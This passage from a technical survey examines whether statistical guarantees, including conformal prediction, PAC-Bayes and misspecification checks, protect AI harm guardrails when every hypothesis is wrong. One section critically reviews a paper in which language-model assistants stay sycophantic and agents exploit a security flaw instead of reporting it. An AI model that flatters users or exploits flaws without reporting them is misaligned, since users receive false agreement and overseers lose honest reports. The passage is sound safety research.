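This is a supermartingale for any loss between 0 and 1. Unlike the likelihood ratios in the harm bound, it does not need a true hypothesis, because its expected loss is taken under the real process. The prior-weighted average of these quantities is also a supermartingale, so Ville's inequality bounds it at all times at once. The Donsker-Varadhan formula then converts this bound into one for every $\rho$. Chugg and colleagues derive dozens of known bounds this way. Their version of Catoni's bound holds at every sample size and is as tight as the original at the planned sample size.

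Instead of realizability, these guarantees need a bounded loss and some reason to expect that new cases will resemble old ones. If the patients are independent draws from one population, a limit on past risk is also a limit on the next patient's risk. The time-uniform bounds allow each observation to depend on earlier ones, but $R$ is then the average of the system's risks at each past step. An agent that has taken 10,000 small risks could take a very large one next without violating the bound. Chugg and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may need further assumptions about the data to be useful.

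For a carrier, even the version for independent patients is uninformative. If the average rate of harm is at most $b$ and a group makes up a fraction $p$ of all cases, the rate in that group is at most $b/p$. Here the bound is 3.0% divided by 1%, or 300%. To infer that carriers have a risk below 5%, the hospital would need a bound of 0.05% on the average rate.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a margin to the output of any prediction program so that the resulting range contains the real outcome with a chosen probability. Suppose a program predicts the level of a liver enzyme after treatment, and a hospital wants an upper limit for each patient. The hospital subtracts the predicted level from the actual level for each of 99 earlier patients whose data were not used to train the program. The limit for the next patient is the prediction plus the largest of these 99 differences.

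This works if the 100 patients are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new patient's error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it is the largest with a probability of 1% (ignoring ties), and the limit holds with a probability of 99%. That probability is the same even if the program is a misspecified Bayesian model or a neural network that nobody understands, though poor predictions make the margin wider.

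That probability is an average over patients. Suppose carriers make up 1% of patients, and the program underestimates every carrier's level by more than any other patient's. In 37% of cases, the 99 earlier patients include no carrier, so the limit is too low for all carriers. Overall, it is too low for 63% of carriers but only 0.4% of other patients, an average of 1%. The guarantee would still hold if the limit failed for every carrier and no one else. At a second hospital where half the patients are carriers, new patients are not exchangeable with the original 99, and the limit would fail for about 32% of them.

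An extension called conformal risk control limits the expected value of a loss, as long as the loss is bounded and never increases when the guardrail becomes stricter. Suppose the hospital gives each patient a risk score and withholds the drug above some cut-off. It takes $n$ earlier patients who all received the drug, counts the reactions among those a given cut-off would have approved, and adds one. It then chooses the most permissive cut-off for which this total is at most 2% of $n+1$. If the patients are exchangeable, the probability that the next one gets the drug and has a reaction is at most 2%. With 149 reactions among 10,000 earlier patients, the total is only about 1.5% of $n+1$ when everyone is approved, so the hospital could give the drug to all patients, including every carrier.

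### Long-run error rates

Exchangeability fails if the world changes, or if an agent's own actions influence the data. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do without it by adjusting the margin after every prediction. Let $\varepsilon$ be the target error rate and $\varepsilon_t$ the rate that the method uses to set the range at step $t$. The update is

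$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = \varepsilon_t + \gamma\,(\varepsilon - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a small step size. An error makes the next range wider, and a success makes it slightly narrower.

If $\varepsilon_t$ falls below 0, the range includes every possible outcome, so no error can occur and $\varepsilon_t$ rises again. Above 1 the range is empty, an error is certain and $\varepsilon_t$ falls. It therefore always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Since $\varepsilon_t$ is also a running total of past errors and successes, this forces the average error rate towards the target:

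$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t - \varepsilon\right| \;\le\; \frac{\max(\varepsilon_1, 1-\varepsilon_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}$$

This bound holds for any data, even if an adversary chooses them, but it can take many predictions to become useful. Gibbs and Candès use a step size of 0.005 in their experiments. If the target error rate and the starting value are both 1%, the right-hand side is about $199/T$, so the error rate could still be as high as 3% after 10,000 predictions and 1.2% after 100,000.

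In one experiment, Gibbs and Candès predicted how much share prices would fluctuate, with a target of 90% coverage. They show four of the twelve stocks, chosen because a fixed margin clearly failed on them. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the fixed margin failed during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage, averaged over two-year windows, stayed as close to 90% as expected if its errors were pure chance.

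Controlling the long-run error rate gives only weak protection against harm. A method could meet a 1% target by giving a range that includes every possible outcome in 99 cases and an empty range in the hundredth. The adaptive method also takes more risk after a run of successes. With the settings above, 200 in a row raise $\varepsilon_t$ from 1% to 2%. After an error, it becomes more cautious to bring the average back down, but this does not help the patient who was harmed. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) describes a later method that also keeps the error rate near the target over shorter periods, but that rate is still an average over the cases in each period.

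Controlling the long-run error rate too tightly can make individual predictions worse. Suppose patients are independent and each range has exactly a 1% chance of being wrong. Among 10,000 patients, the average number of errors is 100, with a standard deviation of about 10. To keep the number much closer to 100, a method would have to depart from the 1% risk by making ranges too wide after more errors than expected and too narrow after fewer.

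*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) studies methods whose average error rate after $T$ predictions is within a constant times $T^{-\beta}$ of the target for every data sequence. It adds up how far the risk of each prediction departs from the target when the data are in fact independent. For $\beta$ up to 1/2, the best total grows like $\sqrt{T}$, as it does for ordinary conformal prediction. For larger $\beta$ it grows like $T^\beta$, so a stricter long-run guarantee makes the total departure grow faster. The adaptive method with a fixed step size has $\beta = 1$, the most demanding case. Even the risk of a single prediction, as the paper defines it, is an average over all the patients who might come next, so a method with exactly a 1% risk at every step could still be wrong about every carrier.

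### Confidence sets for the best available hypothesis

Another approach accepts that all the hypotheses are false and tries to identify the best one, called the pseudo-true hypothesis. *Robust Universal Inference For Misspecified Models* (Park, Balakrishnan and Wasserman, 2023) constructs a set of hypotheses that contains the pseudo-true one with a chosen probability. It builds on universal inference, which splits the data in two, picks the hypothesis that best fits the first half, and keeps every hypothesis whose likelihood on the second half is at least $\delta$ times that of the one it picked. If one of the hypotheses is true, universal inference keeps it with probability at least $1-\delta$.

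If all the hypotheses are false, this can fail even in a simple case. Suppose a coin lands heads slightly more often than tails, and the two hypotheses give heads a probability of 1/4 and 3/4. The pseudo-true hypothesis is 3/4, by a tiny margin. The first half of the data favours 1/4 in about half of all histories. The second half also favours 1/4 in about half of those, usually by enough to eliminate 3/4. A set that should contain the pseudo-true hypothesis 95% of the time therefore misses it about a quarter of the time.

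Park and colleagues correct this by accounting for chance variation in the difference in fit. For a 95% set, a hypothesis stays if its average log-likelihood is no more than about 1.645 standard errors below that of the hypothesis picked from the first half. The permitted gap per observation then shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, so lucky streaks no longer eliminate the better hypothesis. The method requires independent data from one distribution and log-likelihood ratios that do not vary too wildly, and its 95% coverage is approximate in finite samples.

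In the drug example with 10,000 patients, the set typically contains the 1% and 2% hypotheses. It includes the pseudo-true hypothesis, as guaranteed, but the highest probability of harm in the set is only 2%.

The pseudo-true hypothesis can also be an awkward target. Suppose, adapting an example from Park and colleagues, that harm occurs once in 100,000 runs, and the class contains only the hypotheses that it never occurs and that it occurs half the time. The second is pseudo-true, because the first rules out harm that can happen. But 1,000 runs will almost certainly include no harm, so universal inference eliminates the second hypothesis. The corrected version does not solve this. Park and colleagues recommend aiming for the closest hypothesis by a more stable measure, such as the Hellinger distance. That makes sense for many purposes, but here the closest hypothesis would be that harm never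 occurs.

For the Hellinger distance and some others, their method guarantees only that the set contains a hypothesis whose distance from the truth is within a constant factor of the smallest possible. They warn that this guarantee generally does not give valid limits for a quantity calculated from the hypothesis, such as a mean. The probability of harm is also calculated from the hypothesis, so the warning applies to it.

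### Worst cases near the model

A designer can also assume that the model is wrong by a limited amount. Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, consider every distribution within a KL divergence $C$ of the model's and judge an action by its highest expected loss among them. The worst distribution is found by multiplying the model's probability of each outcome by $e^{\lambda L}$, where $L$ is the loss from that outcome, and rescaling. The constant $\lambda$ increases with $C$.

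| Radius $C$ (nats) | Worst-case probability of harm |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 11% |
| 1.27 | 50% |

If the real distribution is within the radius, the worst case is at least as bad as reality. The guarantee therefore assumes a large enough radius instead of realizability, which would correspond to a radius of zero. In the drug example, the radius must be at least 1.27 to cover a carrier. The worst case is then 50% for all other patients too, so the guardrail blocks the drug for everyone.

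A radius estimated from the model's average misfit can be too small to protect a subgroup. The 2% hypothesis has an average divergence of 0.0158 per patient from the real process, but the divergence is 1.27 for carriers and 0.003 for everyone else. With a radius of 0.0158, the worst case is just under 5%, so a guardrail with a 5% threshold would approve the drug for all carriers. Watson and Holmes offer some rules of thumb, such as no longer increasing the radius before the worst case puts 99% of its weight on 1% of the simulated outcomes, but they regard the choice of radius as an open problem.

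Where the designer applies the radius also matters. After 1,000 patients, the 50% hypothesis has a posterior weight of about $10^{-267}$. If the radius limits changes to the posterior weights, moving half the weight to that hypothesis requires a radius of about 307 nats. *Some comments about James Watson's and Chris Holmes' "Approximate Models and Robust Decisions"* (2016) criticises the method because, with a lot of data, the posterior is so concentrated that the distributions within a fixed radius are all nearly the same, and a badly misspecified model can look robust.

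*Decision Making under the Exponential Family* (2024) applies the radius to forecasts of the data instead. It considers every distribution whose average KL divergence from the hypotheses, weighted by the posterior, is below the radius. When the posterior settles on one hypothesis, this leaves every distribution within the full radius of that hypothesis, as in the table above. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) likewise separates uncertainty between hypotheses from misspecification. Its allowance for the uncertainty between hypotheses disappears as the posterior concentrates, so it handles misspecification with a separate adjustment based on KL divergence.

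No KL radius helps if the model considers harm impossible, because multiplying a probability of zero by $e^{\lambda L}$ leaves it at zero. Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025), in *Decision Making under Model Misspecification*, avoid this with a different measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of a large family of functions under two distributions. They prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the real expected cost of a decision is no higher than the worst case, provided that the radius is at least

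$$C_n + \text{the distance from the real process to the nearest hypothesis}$$

The designer can calculate $C_n$, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. The distance to the nearest hypothesis is unknown and does not shrink with more data.

Dellaporta and colleagues tested their new method on a shop deciding how much stock to order after 20 observations of demand. Real demand had two peaks, but the model assumed one. Methods based on the ordinary posterior needed very large radii to include the real distribution, which made their decisions cautious and costly. The new method did better, although a method without any model did slightly better than that when the shop sold five products. In another test, where the model was correct and the data were clean, two of the older methods did best.

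### From averages to groups

A hospital can get a useful bound for carriers of the variant without a true hypothesis if it analyzes them separately from other patients. Suppose 50 of 100 carriers have had a reaction. By the inequality behind Catoni's bound, their real rate is at most 62%, with 95% confidence. The hospital will only do this analysis if someone suspects that the variant matters.

The hospital also doesn't need to single out the variant in advance if its list of groups includes carriers. If each patient's file records 1,000 yes-or-no features, including the variant, there are 2,000 groups, one for each answer to each feature. To bound the rate in all of them at once, the hospital divides the 5% failure probability by 2,000. For 100 carriers, this raises the margin from 12 to 23 percentage points and the bound to 73%, so the guardrail would block the drug for them. If the hospital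 has no data on carriers, their bound is 100%. Missing data therefore makes this guardrail more cautious, whereas the Bayesian bound with four false hypotheses fell to 1%.

The disadvantage is that small groups have to wait. With a 5% threshold, a group with no reactions needs about 2,120 members before the guardrail approves the drug for it. Sharper inequalities for rare events reduce this to about 210. The method also fails if the risk depends on a combination of many features. Ten features that each divide the patients in half leave about ten of 10,000 patients in each group, too few for a useful bound.

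An action that nobody has tried has no data of its own. Any bound on its risk below 100% therefore has to rely on an assumption about how that risk relates to the risks of other actions, and hypotheses are used to make that connection.

| Guarantee | What replaces realizability | What it limits | What it implies for a carrier (true risk 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss regret | Nothing | Total log-loss compared with the best hypothesis | No limit |
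| PAC-Bayes | Bounded loss, and new cases like the old ones | Average loss | No limit (3.0% on average) |
| Conformal prediction | Exchangeable cases | Average error rate | No limit (1% on average) |
| Adaptive conformal prediction | Nothing, but the system must observe each outcome | Long-run error rate | No limit |
| Robust universal inference | Independent data and well-behaved likelihood ratios | The chance of excluding the pseudo-true hypothesis | 2%, which is too low |
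| Worst case within a KL radius | A large enough radius | Expected loss | 50% if the radius is at least 1.27, but also 50% for everyone else |
| Separate bounds for listed groups | A list that includes the relevant group, and new cases like the old ones | Rate of harm in each group | 73% with 100 carriers in the data |

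## Will the data reveal that the hypothesis class is wrong?

Since Bayes' rule only compares hypotheses with one another, the posterior does not show whether they all fit the data badly. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, describe an ideal Bayesian reasoner as certain that one hypothesis in its class is exactly true. Even when the class is wrong, this reasoner gives zero probability to data that would permanently mislead it. The scientist using the method knows that the class may be wrong, and so has to compare the model with the data by some other means.

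### Simulating data from the fitted model

The method that Gelman and Shalizi recommend is the posterior predictive check:

1. Draw a hypothesis at random according to the posterior weights.
2. Use it to simulate a dataset of the same size as the real one.
3. Calculate some statistic, such as a total or a maximum, for both datasets.
4. Repeat many times, and find the share of simulated datasets whose statistic is at least as extreme as the real one.

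A very small share, or p-value, means that the real data would be surprising if the fitted model were true.

Whether a check detects misspecification depends on the statistic it uses. In the drug example, 1% of ordinary patients and 50% of carriers have a reaction. Suppose that every hypothesis assumes a single rate for all patients, and that one of them has the correct average of 1.49%. A typical sample of 10,000 patients contains 149 reactions, and the fitted model also predicts about 149, so comparing the totals reveals no problem. No other statistic that leaves out the gene variant would do better, because without it the reactions look exactly like independent events with a probability of 1.49%. But the 100 carriers in the sample have about 50 reactions, while the model predicts about 1.5. Under the model, the probability of a count that high is below $10^{-60}$.

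Gelman and Shalizi describe how Gelman's group modelled the effect of income on voting in the United States, at first assuming that it was the same in every state. Plotting the fitted curves against the survey results showed that this assumption was wrong. A model with a separate effect for each state then showed that the gap in voting between rich and poor is much wider in Mississippi than in Connecticut. The group never calculated the probability that any of its models was true.

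Some statisticians object that these checks have too little power, meaning they miss too many false models. One reason is that the checks test the model on the same data used to fit it. Gelman and Shalizi leave that dispute open, but point out that all sides want to be able to reject a model before anyone has a better one.

A more general test uses the probability of the whole dataset, so there is no need to choose a statistic. Chatha, Bu and Zelner (2026), in *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation*, train a neural network on simulated datasets to estimate the probability density of any dataset under the model. Their test rejects the model if fewer than 5% of simulated datasets are less probable than the observed one. They tried it on 1,000 simulated epidemics, each in a population of 100. The test rejected the true model in 3.6% of cases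 and each of two false models in 42%. The first false model had no recovery, and in the second the risk of infection didn't depend on how many people were ill. Choosing the model with the smallest prediction error would have been worse, since it would have selected the second false model 90% of the time.

Chatha and colleagues also applied the test to a 1971 influenza outbreak on the island of Tristan da Cunha. In one of their seven models, nobody can catch influenza twice. The island had 284 inhabitants and 365 cases, so a simple count shows that this model is wrong, but the general test did not reject it.

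Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration, Not Compilation*, combined several kinds of check and ran them on 200 faulty statistical programs that run without errors. The checks found 62% of the faults, with false alarms on 2% of correct programs. Adding an automatic search through standard alternative models raised detection to 78%, and a comparison with the correct program, which a guardrail's designer would not have, raised it to 88%.

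### Betting against the model

At best, a predictive check with a 5% threshold has a 5% false-alarm rate for a single planned test. If a hospital repeats the check after every patient, a false alarm becomes much more likely. A betting test avoids this problem by using Ville's inequality, which the sequential harm bound also uses.

Imagine a gambler who starts with one euro and bets against the hypothesis that every patient has a 1.49% risk. Before each patient, the gambler states a probability for each outcome. Afterwards, the gambler's capital changes by the factor

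$$\frac{\text{gambler's probability of what happened}}{\text{hypothesis's probability of what happened}}$$

If the hypothesis is true, the capital is a supermartingale, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 euros is at most 5%, however often the hospital checks. To reject the whole class, the gambler keeps a separate account against each hypothesis, and the alarm sounds once every account has reached 20 euros at some point. If one of the hypotheses is true, a false alarm requires the account against it to reach 20 euros, so the chance of a false alarm is still at most 5%.

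The limit on false alarms is the same for every betting strategy, but the chance of detection depends on the bets. Against the 1.49% hypothesis, a gambler who bets on a reaction rate of 50% for carriers and 1% for everyone else multiplies the capital by about 34 whenever a carrier has a reaction. This gambler needs about 200 patients on average to reach 20 euros. A gambler who ignores the variant can't expect to gain money.

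As with the separate bounds for listed groups, nobody has to know in advance which feature matters, but it does have to be recorded. If each patient's file lists 1,000 features, the gambler can split the euro into 1,000 equal bets, one for each feature that might mark the patients at high risk. The winning bet then has to grow a thousand times as much, which takes about 660 patients instead of 200.

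### Detectors for neural networks

For complex models, the exact posterior is often impossible to calculate, so researchers train neural networks on simulated data to estimate it. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software library for such networks, explains that their output can deviate from the exact posterior when real data differ from the simulations. The estimate may then reflect the network's biases more than the pseudo-true hypothesis.

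Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024) designed a detector for misspecification in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*. One network compresses each dataset into a short list of numbers, and a second turns those numbers into a posterior. During training, an extra penalty pushes the lists from simulated datasets towards a standard normal distribution. The detector then uses the maximum mean discrepancy to measure the distance between the lists from real datasets and those from simulated ones. It flags misspecification if this distance is larger than in 95% of comparisons among simulated datasets.

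Schmitt and colleagues tested their detector on a model of the early COVID-19 epidemic in Germany, using data from three altered versions of the model that each lacked one part. Given a single time series, the detector flagged the three versions in 99.8%, 79% and 63% of cases. Given five time series, it flagged nearly all cases, but a country has only one epidemic of this kind. The detector did not flag the real German data, and Schmitt and colleagues concluded that the model was well specified for that period.

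The compression can also discard the evidence that the model is wrong. When the task was to estimate two averages, a network that kept two numbers per dataset failed to detect that the data were noisier than the model assumed. Two numbers are enough to estimate two averages, so the network could do its task without keeping information about the noise. A network that kept four numbers did detect the extra noise, but the model's wrong assumption degraded its estimates more.

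Later methods test for misspecification by comparing posteriors. Alvey, Contaldi and Pieroni (2025), in *Simulation-based inference with deep ensembles*, train several networks in the same way and compare their posteriors on the real data. Large disagreement can indicate misspecification, but it can also mean that the networks need more training. *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (2025) uses a similar test in cosmology. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) compares the ordinary posterior with one chosen for how well its averaged predictions fit the data. The two have a similar spread if the model is right, but if it is wrong, the ordinary posterior narrows around the best-fitting parameter value while the other stays wide. This test becomes less sensitive when the model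 has many parameters.

### Contexts that have not come up

None of these methods can find an error in a context that the data do not contain. Suppose that the model is right except in a context that occurs independently once in 10,000 cases. The chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ cases is $1 - 0.9999^n$, and for this to reach 95% we need

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9999} \approx 29{,}956$$

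About 30,000 cases give a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of the context, but one example may not be enough to reveal the model's error. If the real probability of harm in that context is 50% and the model puts it at 1%, about half of the examples will end without harm and look normal. About 60,000 cases are needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful example.

Checking the total number of harms would still not reveal the error. The model predicts about 600 harms in 60,000 cases, with a standard deviation of 24, and the rare context adds only about three. Someone would notice those three only if they were already looking at that context separately. If nobody records the harm, collecting more cases does not help.

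### Data that depend on the system's own choices

So far, the system's actions have not affected which cases it observes. When they do, a false model can lead the system to take actions whose results agree with the model. The economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo gave a general account of this in 2016. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, the agent takes the action that is best according to its beliefs, and those beliefs give weight only to the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence *for the data that this action produces*. The agent then has no reason to change its action or its beliefs.

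*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to language models. In its simplest model, an assistant whose objective is user approval can either agree with a user's false belief or correct it. Suppose users approve of 60% of agreeing answers and 80% of corrections. In every hypothesis the assistant considers, the two rates add up to 100%, so if agreement earns approval with probability $\theta$, a correction earns it with probability $1-\theta$. No value of $\theta$ gives both 60% and 80%, so the hypothesis class is misspecified.

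If the assistant always agrees, it sees 60% approval, and the best-fitting hypothesis is $\theta = 0.6$. Under this hypothesis, only 40% of corrections would earn approval, so the assistant continues to agree. The hypothesis is wrong only about the approval rate for corrections, which the assistant never observes. It therefore predicts the data perfectly, and no predictive check or betting test could expose the error.

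Some experimentation would help. If the assistant corrects the user 10% of the time, the best-fitting $\theta$ becomes $0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.56$. Agreement still looks better, and Bayesian updating alone would reverse that only if the assistant corrected the user in more than a quarter of its answers. But the best-fitting hypothesis predicts 44% approval for corrections, while the real rate is 80%. Ten corrections typically earn eight approvals, and the probability of at least that many under the hypothesis is only about 2%, so a check can begin to detect the misspecification.

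A guardrail that never sees the outcomes of blocked actions can fall into a similar trap. Suppose its class contains two false hypotheses about the drug, with equal prior weights. Under one, the risk is 1% for everyone. Under the other, more cautious one, it is 2% for ordinary patients and 90% for carriers. With a 5% threshold, the guardrail at first correctly blocks the drug for all carriers.

From then on, all the data come from ordinary patients. The 1% hypothesis is exactly right about them, so it would pass every check against these data. With $\alpha$ at one in a million, the cautious hypothesis leaves the plausible set after about 4,400 patients on average. The bound for carriers then falls from 90% to 1%, and the guardrail starts to approve the drug for them, although the system has not observed any carriers.

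Once carriers receive the drug, half of them have a reaction. If the first carrier treated has one, the odds of the cautious hypothesis rise by a factor of 90 and it returns to the plausible set. The guardrail then blocks the drug for carriers again, but after about 1,400 more patients, data from ordinary patients remove the cautious hypothesis from the set. This cycle continues if no other hypothesis is available. If carriers had been in the data throughout, the posterior would have concentrated on the cautious hypothesis, because its KL divergence from the real process is about half the other hypothesis's.

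The opposite error, blocking a harmless action, can last even longer. A lemma in *Epistemic Traps* shows that an agent can keep any belief in its class about the risk of an action it never tries.

### What *Epistemic Traps* shows

The paper's main claim is that sycophancy and deception in language models are stable results of rational choice under a false model of the world, and that better rewards alone may not remove them. Xu, Qu and colleagues prove that honesty is the only behaviour that can persist in the assistant if and only if corrections earn approval more than half the time *and* agreement earns it less than half the time. If both rates are above one half, either behaviour can become permanent. If both are below one half, the assistant switches back and forth, because each action makes the other look better. An assistant that knew the real rates would choose the action with the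 higher rate. The threshold of one half comes from the false model's assumption that the two rates add up to 100%, so it need not apply to other false models. The paper uses the same mathematics, with new labels, as its account of hallucination.

In the deception example, an agent can exploit a security flaw or report it. An undetected exploit earns 100 points, a detected one loses 100, and a report earns 10, so exploiting is the better choice if the risk of detection is below 45%. The agent's hypothesis class allows only a certain range of risks. If the whole range is below 45%, the agent always exploits the flaw, whatever happens, and if the whole range is above 45%, it always reports. If the range includes values on both sides, honesty is stable when the real risk is above 45%, but some beliefs the agent can hold would still justify an exploit. The theorem holds whether or not the real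 risk is within the range, so it doesn't depend on misspecification as such.

The experiments used six language models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. In the first experiment, a model chose 50 times between agreeing and correcting, with its last ten choices and their scores in the prompt. Xu, Qu and colleagues varied the two approval rates over a grid and ran each combination ten times. The models rarely agreed with false claims at approval rates where the theory predicts honesty. Results varied widely between runs when both rates were high, and the models switched most often when both were low.

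This matches the predicted pattern, but a false model of approval is only one possible explanation. A model that has agreed ten times in a row has no evidence in its prompt about corrections, so it could keep agreeing even with a correct hypothesis class. A model that simply repeats what was just rewarded and otherwise switches would also switch often when both rates are low. The paper compares its theory with an agent that already knows the real rates, but a correctly specified agent that has to learn them from ten observations would be a better test. The experiment also leaves the models' weights unchanged, so it doesn't show that sycophancy arises this way in training.

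The deception experiment is weaker evidence because the beliefs were written into the prompts. In one version, the prompt stated that the risk of detection was below 10% and that the model rarely updates this estimate, even after failures. The model exploited the flaw nearly every time, even when detection was certain. In another version, the prompt put the risk above 90%, and the model almost never exploited the flaw, even when there was no risk. These results show that language models can act on beliefs given in a prompt, but they provide little evidence about whether models acquire such beliefs by themselves.

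The overconfident agent also differs from the sycophantic assistant in that its data clearly contradict its beliefs. If the risk of detection were 10%, three detections in three attempts would have a probability of one in a thousand, so a predictive check would reveal the mismatch almost immediately.

Xu, Qu and colleagues propose building agents that cannot represent low estimates of risk. This would prevent the exploit in their game, but it works by excluding hypotheses that may be true. The agent would also be just as cautious where there is no danger.

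### After an alarm

An alarm suggests that no hypothesis in the class is correct. If so, the harm bound is not guaranteed for any action, even one unrelated to the misfit. The safest response is to stop treating a low bound as permission to act, and either hand the decision to a human or fall back on an action whose safety does not depend on the model.

A guardrail that stopped at every detectable error, though, would eventually stop for good, perhaps over an error that has no effect on harm. Gelman and Shalizi argue that with enough data, an analyst could reject any model now used in social science. They therefore advise choosing tests that are sensitive to the errors that would invalidate a particular conclusion. For a guardrail, this means comparing predicted and observed harm separately in the contexts where a mistake would do the most damage.

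The next step is to find out what is wrong. Xu, Zeng and colleagues asked language models to repair faulty statistical programs whose errors were invisible in the code. Telling the models which feature of the data the program failed to reproduce raised GPT-5.1's success rate from 33% to 92% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 75% to 100%. If the repair adds a hypothesis to the guardrail's class, the designer should set new prior weights and apply the harm bound only to data that arrive afterwards. Otherwise, the observations that suggested the new hypothesis would also count as evidence for it.

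For learned posteriors, Schmitt and colleagues suggest applying a slower, more robust method only to the datasets that trigger an alarm. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) takes this approach and sets the threshold by the chosen false-alarm rate. In its experiments, the method did not correct contamination too small to cross the threshold.

### When there is no alarm

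How much a passed test should reassure anyone depends on how likely it was to fail if the model was wrong. Suppose that, before the test on the German epidemic, someone had thought it 50% likely that the model had the flaw that the detector finds in 63% of cases. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the probability of the flaw after a silent test is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.37}{0.5 \times 0.37 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 28\%$$

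This probability is lower than before but still substantial. If the flaw affects only contexts that are absent from the data, the data are equally likely to show no sign of a problem with or without the flaw, so the probability stays at 50%.

People and AI models can easily infer too much from a passed test. In the repair experiment by Xu, Zeng and colleagues, some models were told only that the program had passed its ordinary software tests, which check that it runs and returns numbers. Given that information, Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired 25% of the faulty programs, compared with 75% when it received no test result.

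A designer can estimate a test's detection rate beforehand by simulating data with a known error, as Schmitt and Chatha did with their colleagues. The estimate applies only to errors someone thought to simulate, and Jewson notes that even very complex models may be misspecified.

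## Can the hypothesis class be made broad enough to contain the truth?

One response to errors that nobody has thought of is to include every hypothesis that a computer program can express, instead of choosing hypotheses by hand. A leaking seal or a gene variant would then be in the class even if no engineer had considered it. This is the strongest defence of realizability, because it assumes only that some program, however long, describes how the data and the harm arise.

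### Every program as a hypothesis

Ray Solomonoff proposed such a class in 1964. Imagine a computer that can run any program, and feed it a program made of coin flips. A particular program of 10 bits comes up with probability 1/1,024, and each extra bit halves the chance. Solomonoff's mixture $M$ gives a sequence of data $x$ the probability that the output of this computer begins with $x$:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

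Here $U$ is the computer, $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, and the sum runs over the programs whose output begins with $x$. Up to a constant factor, this is the same as a Bayesian mixture in which each hypothesis $\rho$ has a prior weight of $2^{-K(\rho)}$, where $K(\rho)$ is the length of its shortest program. The central theorem, which appears in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, is that

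$$M(x) \ge 2^{-K(\rho)}\,\rho(x)$$

for every hypothesis $\rho$ whose probabilities a program can approach from below. For a true hypothesis of 1,000 bits, the mixture's total excess log-loss is therefore at most 693 nats over the entire future. The sequential harm bound also applies to this class if one of the programs is true, although it requires a tiny $\alpha$.

### An agent that avoids whatever has never happened

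Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent around a class of this kind. The agent receives rewards and has a mentor, such as a human, who can choose an action in its place. At each step it takes the most probable world models until their combined weight exceeds a fraction $\beta$, for example 95%. It then picks the plan whose worst-case expected reward across these models is highest. If every plan has a worst-case value of zero, the mentor decides. The agent also sometimes defers when the mentor would earn more according to a world model and a mentor model drawn at random from its posterior.

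The main safety theorem is about an event $E$ that has never happened. The probability that the agent itself ever causes $E$ for the first time is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true world model $\mu$ and $c_E$ is a positive constant that depends on the event.

The proof relies on a false hypothesis, $\mu_E$, that agrees with $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Before $E$ happens, no data can separate the two models, so the weight of $\mu_E$ is always $c_E$ times the weight of $\mu$. The argument from the sequential harm bound shows that the weight of $\mu$ probably never falls far below its prior value. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, $\mu_E$ is therefore always among the models the agent considers, and every plan that would immediately cause $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses a different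 plan or defers to the mentor.

Nobody has to define $E$ or even think of it, which is an advantage over the harm bounds, where each hypothesis has to specify what counts as harm. But the theorem applies equally to harmless novelties, so an agent with $\beta$ very close to 1 may leave almost everything new to its mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the chance of deferring goes to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. If the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a coin, and heads earns twice as much, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

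The proof works only if the class contains $\mu_E$ whenever it contains $\mu$. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by using the class of all world models that a program can run within a given limit on time and memory, such as time polynomial in the number of steps. The true environment has to fit within the limit, and there must be a fast enough test for whether a given action, after a given history, counts as $E$. Suppose an agent can order DNA by post, and $E$ is ordering a sequence that would start a pandemic. If working out what a sequence does takes more computation than the limit allows, $\mu_E$ may be missing from the class, in which case the theorem gives no protection.

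Cohen and Hutter argue that a small $w(\mu)$ matters less than it seems, because the mentor could choose the actions for a long time before the agent starts, and the data from that period would raise the weight of $\mu$. The data would not raise $c_E$, because the ratio between the two weights stays the same if the mentor never causes $E$. If a description of $E$ adds 200 bits to the world model, $c_E$ is about $6 \times 10^{-61}$, and a failure probability of 5% requires $1-\beta$ to be about $3 \times 10^{-62}$ even when the agent is almost certain of $\mu$.

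### LawZero's version

In the 2026 design from LawZero, Bengio and colleagues describe the world as an endless list of statements, each true or false, in ordinary language, mathematics or code, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". A causal model is a program that gives a rule for determining whether each statement is true from a finite number of other statements and some random bits. The prior gives every causal model a positive weight and favours short ones. $P^*$ stands for the true probabilities, and $P_n$ for the posterior after $n$ records.

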